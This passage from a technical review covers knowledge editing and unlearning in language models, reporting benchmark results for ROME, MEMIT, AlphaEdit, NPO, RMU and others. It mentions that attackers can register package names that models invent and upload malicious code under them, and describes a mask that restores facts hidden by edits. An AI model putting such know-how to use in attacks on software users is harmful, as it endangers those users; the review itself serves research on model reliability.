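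Guo and colleagues address another weakness in diffusion language models, which is that an edit made in one direction often fails when the question is reversed. Their Multi-View Edit hides different parts of the same statement in turn, including the subject, and fits the edit to all the resulting versions. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream, while published editors for ordinary language models gained less than three points. The method needs the words on both sides of a gap, so it doesn't transfer directly to models that only predict the next token. The scores of the two 2026 methods can't be ranked against each other because they come from different models and tests.

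### A clear subject and a known answer

Locate-then-edit methods need a relation, one right answer to write in, and a subject whose last token supplies the key. The benchmarks provide all three. CounterFact comes from Wikidata, a public database of facts, so the true answer is always recorded. MEMIT also excludes conflicting requests, which give two different answers for the same subject and relation.

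Some learned falsehoods fit this format. If a model gives the wrong author for a real paper, the title is the subject and a library catalog lists the correct author. Others fit less well. The claim that people use a tenth of their brains is about people in general, and "vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless phrase rather than a wrong answer to a question. Meng and colleagues did not study numerical or logical knowledge, so ROME's success with landmarks and professions doesn't show that it could correct such claims.

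The invented RFM reference has no suitable subject for an edit and no single correct answer. A developer could edit the model to link the topic to the real paper by Fader and colleagues, but a user who wants five papers would still need four more, and the model could invent those. Blocking the invented title would not stop the model from making up another. A memory such as SERAC's might catch close variants of the blocked title, but it could also reject a real paper with a similar title.

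References that are only partly wrong are better candidates for editing, because each has a real title and a correct record exists for it. They were also far more common than invented works in Niimi's sample. But a developer would need at least one edit for every paper whose details the model gets wrong, and perhaps separate edits for its authors, journal and pages. MEMIT's largest test covered 10,000 edits, a tiny fraction of the number of scholarly papers. A developer with a catalog complete enough to supply all those corrections could let the model look up references in it instead.

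## Independent tests of edits: does the correction hold?

Most of the success rates in the previous section come from papers that introduced an editing method. They usually measure whether a model prefers the new answer right after an edit, on prompts that closely resemble the one used for the edit. To correct a chatbot, an edit must also make the model write out the new answer in ordinary use, apply it to related questions, and keep giving it after further training and edits. Later tests checked these requirements separately, and locate-then-edit methods did badly on most of them.

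### Writing out the whole answer

Many benchmarks score edits with teacher forcing. The scoring program gives the model the question and the correct answer's earlier tokens, then checks whether the model predicts the next one. The model therefore never has to continue from its own mistakes. Suppose the question is whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and the correct answer is Horacio Coppola. A model that would have started with the wrong first name still receives "Horacio" before it predicts the surname, and it gets partial credit if the surname is right.

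Suppose an answer has four tokens and an edited model predicts each one correctly 90% of the time when given the correct earlier tokens. Its per-token accuracy is 90%, but if the errors are independent, it writes the complete answer on its own only 0.9⁴ of the time, or about 66%.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared this kind of scoring with a more realistic test. They assembled 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets and edited each model only on questions it had answered wrongly. With Llama 2 7B, six editing methods averaged 38.5% in the realistic test and about 96% under the usual scoring. In the realistic test, GRACE and WISE, which store edits in added memories, scored 1.2% and 21.6%, while the other four methods averaged 52%.

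To find the causes, the researchers varied the test conditions for 3,000 questions on Llama 3 8B. Each row in the table adds one change to those in the rows above it. The figures are percentages.

| Change to the test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (usual scoring) | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Task instructions come before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
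| The model continues from its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Another model judges the answer as a whole | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| The model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

Removing teacher forcing lowered ROME's score by about 8 points and MEMIT's by 12. Letting the model's output run until it ended on its own lowered the scores more, by about 23 and 18 points. The usual scoring cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides any errors that follow. One edited model's output correctly gave Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first Nobel laureate in physics but then kept repeating the name. Another model's answer about April Fools' Day began correctly with "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

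A reader would still learn Röntgen's name from the repetition, so not all of these failures mean that the edit was lost, but they do show that the edited model was unfit for ordinary use.

### Errors the model really made

A benchmark can also overstate success by including facts the model already knew. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 7B correctly answered between 37% and 61% of the questions in three common datasets before any editing. For their own benchmark, HalluEditBench, they took facts on 26 topics from Wikidata and kept only those that a given model got wrong. This left more than 12,000 errors for each of three models, and they tested about 2,000 per model.

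Every model therefore started at 0%. A fine-tuning method that had scored close to 100% on the older datasets corrected only about 60% of these errors in two of the models, and MEMIT's score dropped similarly. GRACE and putting the correct fact in the prompt worked best, and neither changes the original weights.

GRACE's success here seems to contradict its score of 1.2% in the other study. This is probably because HalluEditBench measures basic success with the original question, and GRACE substitutes its stored value only when the model's internal state closely matches a stored key. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, adding a few words of instruction before the question lowered GRACE's score from 99.8% to 41.2%, even with teacher forcing. In HalluEditBench, too, GRACE made models worse at answering the same question in other forms.

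Those other forms were rephrased, yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed questions. Every method except putting the fact in the prompt improved the scores only slightly or lowered them. Before editing, the models already answered some of these questions correctly, despite failing the original one. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but a wrong answer to one wording doesn't prove that the model has stored a falsehood, since it may have learned the right answer and failed to produce it.

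Huang and colleagues also told the edited models for up to ten turns that their corrected answers were wrong. Models that had the fact only in the prompt abandoned the corrected answer more readily than the others. Slocum and colleagues found the same pattern in their tests of planted beliefs.

HalluEditBench leaves out any question with more than one correct answer, because the researchers could not reliably tell whether a model had hallucinated. This rule excludes requests like Niimi's request for papers on RFM analysis. The benchmark therefore covers real errors, but not the kind of request that most often leads to fabricated citations.

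### Negated questions

One of CounterFact's edits changes the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, from French to English. Liu and colleagues made the edit with either "is English" or "is not English", then asked the model to continue either "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" or the same words followed by "not", testing all four combinations. If the edit conveyed the sentence's meaning, "English" should appear often when the edit and the prompt agree and rarely when they conflict.

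They tried this with nine locate-then-edit methods on four datasets and two models, making 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The table gives the results for AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B, as the percentage of prompts for which the model's output exactly matched the edited answer:

| Dataset | Edit "is", prompt "is" | Edit "is", prompt "is not" | Edit "is not", prompt "is not" | Edit "is not", prompt "is" |
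|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6 | 73.1 | 96.0 | 83.0 |
| zsRE | 94.2 | 87.5 | 93.6 | 86.8 |
| MQuAKE | 91.4 | 53.4 | 89.8 | 73.2 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 65.4 | 4.2 | 64.2 | 36.2 |

The other eight methods produced similar results on this model. After an ordinary edit with these methods, the model gave the edited answer to 67% to 77% of the negated CounterFact prompts and 83% to 89% of the negated zsRE prompts.

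Liu and colleagues think the edits rely on shortcuts. They compare editing to an adversarial attack on an image classifier, in which a little noise, meaningless to a person, makes the classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Both procedures search for a small change that produces a chosen output. An edit's objective specifies when the model should answer "English" but not when it shouldn't, so the edit can meet the objective by linking "Darrieux" directly to "English", regardless of what the rest of the sentence means.

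These methods change the edited layer's output at the last token of the subject's name, which helps explain the result. The models process text from left to right, so their internal state at "Darrieux" is the same whether "is" or "is not" comes next. The edited layer adds the same signal in both cases, and only later processing can take the negation into account.

Language models may handle negation badly even without editing. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models misjudge negated statements, and that editing negated facts into them with AlphaEdit helped only slightly. Liu and colleagues give no figures for unedited models on the negated prompts, so we can't tell how much of the failure the editing caused. Also, "is not" has no single correct continuation, and people often deny exactly what a listener would expect, as in "is not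 French but Belgian". A model might therefore give the expected answer after "not" even if it has the fact right.

This reply explains the last column of the table less well. The prompt there contains no negation to misread, yet editing a model with "is not English" usually made it answer "English" on three of the four datasets.

The exception is Wiki-CounterFact. Liu and colleagues describe all nine methods as collapsing on all four datasets, but on this one Llama 3 gave the edited answer to only 4% to 8% of negated prompts. By CounterFact's usual, looser measure, the edited answer still outranked the old one on 76% to 81% of them. The negation failure is therefore common but less uniform than they suggest.

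Their other test gives the shortcut account mixed support. They asked edited models whether a statement such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" was true. After AlphaEdit, Llama 3 answered "true" for 76.5% of such CounterFact statements, but Qwen2.5 7B for only 31.2%. These figures exclude statements that a model labeled true both before and after editing, so Llama 3's figure largely reflects changed answers. A bare link between "Darrieux" and "English" would not obviously make a model answer "true", which suggests that some edits to Llama 3 affected more than one word. However, the score counts only "true" answers to statements that match the edit, so a model that answered "true" to everything would also score well.

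The shortcut account fits how locate-then-edit methods work and explains most of the negation results. The evidence leaves open the possibility that edits carry some meaning, and it does not extend to methods that train a model on many varied examples.

### Ripple effects and multi-step questions

Correcting one fact should change the answers to other questions that depend on it. Researchers call these changes ripple effects. If an edit changes a model's answer about who OpenAI's chief scientist is from Ilya Sutskever to Jakub Pachocki, its answer about where the chief scientist was born should also change from Russia to Poland.

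Huang and colleagues asked edited models questions with up to six steps. Putting the new fact in the prompt sometimes helped a little, but the other methods mostly left the models less accurate than before editing. The unedited models answered some multi-step questions correctly despite getting wrong the single fact on which the answer seemed to depend. They may have memorized the final answer, in which case a correct reply doesn't prove that the model reasoned from the fact.

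Gao and colleagues, whose training on background stories was described above, also tested whether edits survive when a model reasons step by step before it answers. For updates about officials, companies and headquarters, locate-then-edit methods lost nearly all of their success even on the original question:

| Method | Correct when answering at once | Correct after step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
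| ROME | 90.3% | 5.3% |
| MEMIT | 91.2% | 9.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.5% | 17.5% |

Models trained on multi-step questions about the stories answered at least 98% of these questions correctly after reasoning. On questions that combined two or three new facts, reasoning raised such a model's accuracy from 71.9% to 99.0%. Many current models reason at length before replying, so an edit that works only for immediate answers would be of little use in them.

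The stories contributed to the improvement. Liu and colleagues had edited single statements, with nothing to explain why the new answer was true. In their own training procedure, Gao and colleagues found that such bare statements led to worse recall and reasoning than stories did. A copy of the model generated the training answers, and its reasoning sometimes described the bare statement as contrary to real-world knowledge and accepted only because the user wanted it. A model trained on that reasoning learned to treat the new fact as a temporary assumption.

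Implausible facts remained difficult to teach. On a set of deliberately false edits, a model trained only on final answers got 89.0% of multi-step questions right when it answered immediately, but 43.6% when it reasoned first. In one case, it recalled the planted fact that Harry Kendall Thaw, an American who died in 1947, had married the Indian film director Vishal Bhardwaj, then labeled the marriage fictional and reverted to what it had learned in pretraining. Training on the reasoning as well as the answers raised the reasoning-first score to 83.0%.

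This weakness may matter less when a developer corrects real errors. A popular myth could be an exception, because pretraining may have taught the model many other claims that support it. Gao and colleagues also saw edited models occasionally apply a new fact where it didn't belong.

### Finding the old answer again

An edit that changes a model's output may leave the old fact in the weights. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for a way to restore old answers without knowing which fact had been edited. They used a mask that keeps some of the edited layer's weights and sets the others to zero. They trained one mask for each combination of model and editing method, using CounterFact edits whose original answers they knew, and then applied it to edits they had not used in training.

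The edited models preferred the old answer for between 0% and 7% of facts. With the mask, which removed 4.5% to 15.3% of the layer's weights, they preferred it for most of the unseen facts:

| Model | Old answer preferred after ROME | Old answer preferred after MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 82% | 74% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68% | 70% |

A mask could achieve this by damaging the new answer, so the researchers also compared the model's top prediction with the one it had made before editing. The two matched for 60% to 78% of the unseen facts. The mask can only delete weights, and they used the same one for every fact, so it could hardly have supplied all those answers, which must have come from information still in the model.

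Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress facts rather than overwrite them. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit made the edited layer's contribution to the answer about 35 times as strong as normal. Attention in later layers then picked up this signal over the original fact, while the MLPs in those layers behaved much as before. The mask removed the excess attention. With the mask in place, the success rate of new ROME edits fell from 98% to 38%, so most edits seem to depend on the weights the mask deletes.

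This fits Hase and colleagues' suggestion that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. It may also explain the poor ripple effects, because questions that involve the fact indirectly may not trigger the signal. Holmov and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit or MEND.

### Edits after further training

Developers often fine-tune a model after editing it, for instance to adapt it to a new task. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects earlier edits in 254 combinations of model, dataset, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. The training data, such as multiple-choice questions on commonsense reasoning, was unrelated to the edited facts. The paper compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, with methods that need less compute, such as LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and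 trains small matrices added to them.

The table shows the success rate for 1,000 zsRE edits before and after fine-tuning on the commonsense questions:

| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
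| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

LoRA weakened the edits in every case, while full fine-tuning hardly affected those in GPT-J but erased most of those in Llama 2. A developer would therefore have to repeat the tests for each model. AlphaEdit's edits were often more fragile than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's safeguard may be the cause, because it places edits in unused directions, which later training can change without hurting performance on the new task.

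Freezing the edited layers during fine-tuning did not protect the edits. In one experiment with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2, 90.6% of the edits still worked after researchers fine-tuned all layers, but only 60.3% did after they fine-tuned only the unedited layers. Fine-tuning fewer layers probably forces larger changes in each, which disrupts the signals an edit depends on.

When fine-tuning erases an edit, the old answer doesn't always come back. One model originally gave Paris as the city where the engraver Laurent Cars worked. An edit changed the answer to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning it became London. Fine-tuning could likewise replace a correction with a new error that nobody has tested for.

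### Damage from many edits

A developer who corrects errors as users report them has to edit the same model repeatedly. Yang and colleagues simulated this by editing the answers to 1,000 questions one at a time, then testing under realistic conditions after the last edit. ROME's success rate fell to 0.1% in all three models, and MEMIT's to 0.2% or less. Models edited with either method also lost nearly all of their correct answers to unrelated questions. GRACE left the unrelated answers intact, but at most 2.2% of its edits worked. Fine-tuning one layer had the highest success rate, averaging 40.5%, but it also damaged most unrelated answers.

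MEMIT was designed to make many edits together, so this is a harsh test of it. But even when the researchers made all 1,000 edits in a single batch, fewer than 30% succeeded in Llama 3 8B, compared with about 65% for single edits on a larger set of questions. In a smaller experiment, they made 100 edits in five batches and retested the earlier edits after each batch. The first batch worked well initially but deteriorated quickly, and each new batch was less successful than the last.

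AlphaEdit, which Yang and colleagues did not test, had also collapsed after 5,000 edits in Suresh and Hariharan's replication. The background-story method lost only a little of its earlier success over five successive batches.

A single edit can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text, which Holmov and colleagues measured as a rise in perplexity. On average, one ROME edit raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5, and in extreme cases to more than a million. Edits to Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 had much smaller effects. The success score for the edited fact would not reveal this damage, so developers have to test the model's general abilities separately.

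### Editing against invented names

All of these tests concern facts with a known answer. Invented software packages are a closer parallel to fabricated citations. Programmers often ask a model which packages to install for a task, and models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can then register the invented name and upload malicious code under it.

In *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B for Python packages that work with the tools of a European weather center. The answer mixed real packages, such as "cffi" and "iris", with the invented names "ecmwfr" and "pyeawr". The request involves no single subject with a wrongly stored property, and it has no single right answer that an edit could insert. The model can already name some suitable packages. Liu and colleagues therefore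 describe the error as a misplaced boundary between valid and invalid names, which an edit should move without prescribing a particular reply.

Their method, BOUND, first looks for the parts of the model that most affect this boundary. It compares the scores the model gives to the opening tokens of invented and real names, and calculates which weight matrices, in attention or MLPs, have the most influence on the difference. It then adds small LoRA matrices to the top five and trains only those, with three objectives:

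- **Keep real names likely.** For each prompt, BOUND collects the real packages that the model named in five answers and trains the model to produce a list of them. The loss is the average of −log P over the tokens in that list.
- **Make invented names unlikely.** For each invented name with probability p, the loss is −log(1 − p). It is about 0.69 when p is 0.5 and only 0.01 when p is 0.01, so training concentrates on the inventions the model is most inclined to make.
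- **Leave other behavior alone.** BOUND compares the next-token probabilities before and after editing, on prompts about real packages and on the original request, and penalizes any difference.

BOUND minimizes a weighted sum of the three:

total loss = real-name loss + 0.15 × invented-name loss + 0.03 × change in other behavior

The researchers tested three open models with 6.7 to 8 billion weights. They selected prompts for which more than half of a model's answers contained an invented package, used 50 at a time for editing, and kept the rest for testing. A package counted as real if it was in PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, and had a release from before the model's training data ended. The table gives the share of recommended packages that did not exist, averaged over the models:

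| Task | Before editing | After BOUND | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending packages, prompts used for editing | 44.6% | 9.0% | 79.9% |
| Recommending packages, unseen prompts | 44.2% | 15.3% | 65.4% |
| Writing installation commands | 33.4% | 22.0% | 34.0% |
| Writing code | 26.2% | 22.8% | 12.8% |

The reduction was smallest for code, where the model names packages only indirectly, by importing modules. Even for recommendations, 31% of answers to unseen prompts still contained at least one invented package, down from 86%. Most scores on a standard programming test changed by no more than about two percentage points.

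A model can also avoid invented names by naming hardly any packages, so the researchers counted how many answers contained at least one real package. On unseen prompts, BOUND slightly raised the average share of such answers, from 80% to 82%, although the share fell in one of the three models. After the researchers adapted ROME to the task, only 1.5% of Llama 3.1's answers to unseen prompts named a real package, and 43% of the few packages it did name were invented. MEMIT preserved the real recommendations but barely reduced the invented ones. Neither ROME nor MEMIT was designed for requests without a subject, so these results mostly confirm that the two methods suit this task poorly.

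Removing the objectives one at a time showed that BOUND needs all three. Without the objective for real names, the share of answers with a real package fell from 82% to 15%. Without the penalty on invented names, 56% of the packages were invented, a higher share than before editing. So teaching a model real names doesn't necessarily stop it from inventing others. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same lists of real packages did reduce invention on unseen prompts by 38%, but BOUND reduced it much more.

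The improvement on unseen prompts is the most important result for fabricated citations. BOUND penalized only the names invented in response to 50 prompts, so blocking those names can't explain the improvement. The model may already have had some signal that separates real names from invented ones, as the probes of Naboulsi and of Chen and colleagues suggest for references. It may also have learned to fall back on popular packages. The study can't rule this out, because any package that existed counted as valid, even if it didn't suit the task.

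References would be harder to handle than package names. A package name is short and either appears in the index or doesn't, whereas a reference can combine a real title with two real authors and an invented third. Penalizing the whole reference would also make its correct parts less likely, so a developer would probably need a separate boundary for each field. The field-specific probes of Chen and colleagues also suggest this. Bibliographic databases have more gaps than a package index that defines which packages exist, so training a model on database lookups could teach it to avoid obscure but genuine papers.

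## Unlearning: the methods and their benchmarks

Unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training data, whereas factual editing aims to change a particular answer. Most unlearning research concerns private records, copyrighted books and dangerous knowledge. Little of that material is false, so methods that work on it may not suit a model that makes false statements.

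### The goal, and why retraining is the standard

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, state the goal formally. Let D be the training data and A the training procedure, which involves some randomness. The forget set D_f is the part of D to remove, and the retain set D_r is everything else. An unlearning method U takes the trained weights θ = A(D) and returns new ones. It achieves exact unlearning if

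U(θ, D_f) has the same probability distribution as A(D_r)

The definition compares distributions because two training runs on the same data rarely end with identical weights. It covers the weights as well as the answers, so a model that matches a retrained one on a finite list of prompts may still not satisfy the definition.

Retraining from scratch on the retain set meets this definition automatically, so researchers use it as the reference standard. But it means repeating all of the training for each request. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from European data protection law, under which a company has 30 days to remove someone's data. If Bob asks for removal 31 days after Alice, the company can't combine the two requests. Practical methods therefore adjust the existing weights and only approximate a retrained model.

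Two of the main benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, avoid retraining from scratch by fine-tuning a finished model on new text. The reference model needs only the same short fine-tuning without the forget set, so it can be compared directly with the unlearned model. But the model being tested learned the material recently and from a known source, unlike a myth absorbed in pretraining.

### Gradient ascent

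The simplest method runs training backwards. An ordinary training step subtracts the gradient of the prediction loss from the weights. Gradient ascent adds it, using only the forget set, so each step makes that text less probable. This is the same as minimizing

L_GA(θ) = E[log π_θ(y | x)]

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to response y after prompt x, and E averages over the forget set.

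This loss has no minimum, because the logarithm of the probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a simple classifier, in which the size of each update to the forgotten answer's weights is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model still gives that answer. This factor rises from 0.1 when p is 0.9 to 0.999 when p is 0.001. Gradient ascent thus makes its largest updates when the model has almost nothing left to forget, and it keeps making them at every further step.

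Gradient ascent changes weights that other knowledge also depends on, so the whole model deteriorates. Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse. In their experiments, gradient ascent briefly brought the model closer to a retrained one, then made it worse on every measure until it wrote gibberish. Stopping early can prevent this, but they found no consistent pattern in when to stop.

A common remedy, called gradient difference, also trains the model normally on the retain set. Another penalizes changes in the model's predictions on that set. Both protect only the kinds of knowledge that the retain set represents.

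### Negative preference optimization

Preference training normally shows a model a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. Negative preference optimization, or NPO, uses only the worse one, which is the text to forget. It minimizes

L_NPO(θ) = (2/β) · E[log(1 + (π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))^β)]

where π_ref is the original model and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The ratio r = π_θ/π_ref starts at 1 and falls as the model forgets. Because of the 1 inside the logarithm, the loss can't go below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied, for each example, by

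w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

With β = 1, the weight starts at 2/2 = 1. When the statement's probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, the weight is 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. Under gradient ascent the weight would still be 1, so NPO does less damage after a statement has become unlikely. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simple logistic model, the parameters drift in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to its logarithm under NPO.

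The benefit depends on β:

| Probability relative to the original | Weight under gradient ascent | Weight under NPO, β = 1 | Weight under NPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One tenth | 1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| One hundredth | 1 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| One ten-billionth | 1 | Almost 0 | 0.18 |

Lee and colleagues used β = 0.1, at which NPO initially behaves much like gradient ascent. The probability of a long passage can still fall to a ten-billionth of its starting value quite soon, because it is the product of the token probabilities, and halving 33 of them is enough. In their tests, however, NPO without protection for the retain set destroyed the model, as gradient ascent did.

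A gentler push also forgets less. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that gradient ascent removed the targeted data more strongly than NPO.

When Zhang and colleagues combined NPO with training on the retain set, the model answered questions about the forget set in fluent sentences that followed the old template but contained wrong details. This is a good result by the formal definition of unlearning, since a model that had never seen the data would also have to guess. But for a developer who wants fewer false statements, unlearning has replaced the old answer with a fabrication.

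### Scrambling internal states, or teaching a refusal

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, changes what happens inside the model instead of directly lowering the probability of an answer. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes its two parts, which one can write as

L_RMU(θ) = E‖h_θ(x_f) − c·u‖² + α · E‖h_θ(x_r) − h_ref(x_r)‖²

Here h is the internal state at one chosen layer, x_f is text from the forget set and x_r is text from the retain set. The vector u is a fixed random direction, and c sets how far to push the state along it. The first term pushes the state toward the same meaningless point on all forget-set text, so later layers have little information for producing an answer. The second term keeps the state close to the original model's on retain-set text, and α sets the weight of this term.

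Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, describe CUT, a method similar to RMU that uses a meaningful direction instead of a random one. They record the model's internal state for "You are a novice at" a dangerous subject, subtract the state for "You are an expert at" it, and push the model in the direction of the difference. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random vector with one associated with truth. The model's scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, rose while it unlearned other material. This gain in general truthfulness doesn't supply correct answers to questions about the forgotten subject.

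A fourth approach trains the model to answer "I don't know". Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, paired each forget-set question with one of 100 versions of this reply and minimized

L_IDK(θ) = L(retain set) + L(forget-set questions with "I don't know" as the answer)

Both terms are ordinary prediction losses, so neither drives a probability toward zero without limit. But the refusal can spread to other questions. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also said "I don't know" to commonsense questions. The method also departs from the formal goal of matching a retrained model, which would often guess. When the forgotten material is false, though, a refusal is usually better than a guess.

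### What TOFU, MUSE and WMDP measure

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) uses 200 authors invented by GPT-4, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. The reference model learns only the others. To score forgetting, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio for each question:

truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers / probability of a reworded correct answer

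Each probability is adjusted for the length of the answer. For example, one question asks which genre Carmen Montenegro writes in. The correct answer is historical fiction, and one wrong answer is romance. A model that remembers the author will give the wrong answers a low probability relative to the correct one, so its ratio will be low. A statistical test then compares the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the reference model, and its p-value is the forget quality. A p-value above 0.05 means the test found no reliable difference between the two models. That result is weaker evidence when the forget set is small, because a test with only 40 questions can miss a sizeable difference.

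TOFU also measures utility on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. It combines nine scores with a harmonic mean, so a single score near zero brings the result close to zero. In the original tests, none of the four methods (gradient ascent, two variants with a retain set, and "I don't know" training) forgot well and left the model usable. One unlearned model answered a question about an author's plans with "running running running". In a typical run, scores fell most for the other invented authors, less for real authors and hardly at all for general facts, much as factual edits tend to affect neighboring subjects. When Zhang and colleagues later removed 20 authors, only NPO with a retain loss passed the test while keeping most of the model's utility.

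MUSE uses two sets of real text, BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, and sets six requirements. The data owner wants the model not to reproduce the text, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was in the training data. The developer wants the model to keep its other knowledge and the method to handle large forget sets and successive requests. For the first two requirements and for retained knowledge, MUSE measures how much the model's output overlaps with the correct text.

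The privacy test compares how well the model predicts the forgotten text with how well it predicts similar text it never saw. Predicting the forgotten text too well shows that the model still retains it, and predicting it too poorly shows that the model was trained to avoid it. On the news articles, gradient ascent came closest to passing, but it also reduced the model's other knowledge to zero. Every method that kept the model usable failed by a wide margin. Utility also fell as forget sets grew and as unlearning requests accumulated.

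WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) tests for hazardous knowledge with thousands of four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. An unlearned model should score near 25%, the rate for guessing, while keeping its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. After unlearning with CUT, the small model Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% in biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% in cybersecurity, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. However, its accuracy dropped sharply on virology and computer security, the MMLU topics closest to the forgotten material.

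WMDP has no retrained model for comparison. Li and colleagues used a sample of biology papers and computer code to represent each dangerous field, and judged success by which questions the model could no longer answer. Their situation is closer to that of a developer who wants to remove a widespread myth but can't list every page the model learned it from.

### Results in 2026

Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, ran the main methods again alongside their own, called MASC. MASC lowers the score of each forgotten token only until that token no longer dominates the model's own leading alternatives, and it stops once this holds for enough tokens. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that doesn't need the original model's probabilities. The table shows how well the models answered questions about the forgotten and retained material in MUSE,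 on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Method | News, forgotten | News, retained | Books, forgotten | Books, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 66.5 | 54.9 | 47.1 | 69.1 |
| Retrained reference | 32.6 | 55.3 | 30.3 | 68.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 25.3 | 34.4 | 0 | 41.2 |
| NPO with a retain penalty | 51.8 | 44.4 | 23.3 | 67.7 |
| RMU | 47.8 | 42.0 | 22.4 | 60.8 |
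| SimNPO | 45.8 | 37.0 | 0 | 47.8 |
| MASC | 19.4 | 23.1 | 30.9 | 65.3 |

The goal is to match the retrained model, which still scores about 30 on material it never saw, so a zero in the "forgotten" columns is not a perfect result. On the books, MASC came close to the retrained model on both measures, and NPO with a retain penalty kept even more of the other knowledge. On the news articles, no method came close, possibly because the forgotten and retained articles come from the same collection and look alike, whereas the retain set for the books is encyclopedia-style pages about the books.

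MASC also took only 65 seconds on the books, compared with about 43 minutes for NPO with a retain penalty. NPO's results may depend heavily on its settings. Lee and colleagues had measured its retained knowledge at only 44.6, not 67.7, with the same penalty on the same books.

RMU hardly worked on TOFU. After unlearning, the model's answers about the forgotten authors still overlapped with the original answers by 92%, compared with 40% for the retrained model. By contrast, Xu and colleagues report that RMU greatly reduced hazardous knowledge on WMDP. RMU disrupts knowledge of a whole field, so it may be poorly suited to separating some invented authors from others.

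Rankings also depend on which metrics a benchmark includes in its score. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) compared eight methods with ten metrics. Xu and colleagues point out that leaving privacy out of the combined score reversed the OpenUnlearning ranking in favor of gradient difference. A developer who wants to remove a myth has no reason to hide that the model was once trained on it, so a ranking that includes privacy could lead to the wrong choice.

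### Forgetting too little and too much

TOFU and MUSE can miss two failures, which *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) calls under-forgetting and over-forgetting. An under-forgetting model doesn't give a fact when asked directly but still gives it in answer to another question. An over-forgetting model loses facts it should have kept.

Their benchmark, SUITE, uses facts that models learned in pretraining. It has four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. For each of 25 facts per topic, SUITE asks three kinds of question, with 15 variants of each:

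- Direct: how many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?
- Reverse: which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?
- Indirect: how many seconds into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 occur?

A fact counts as forgotten only if none of the answers reveals it. To detect over-forgetting, SUITE includes questions about subjects at increasing distances from the topic, starting with the same shuttle's earlier flights. Other questions merely resemble the forgotten ones, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 meters. Still others share a word with them, such as how deep the ocean trench Challenger Deep is.

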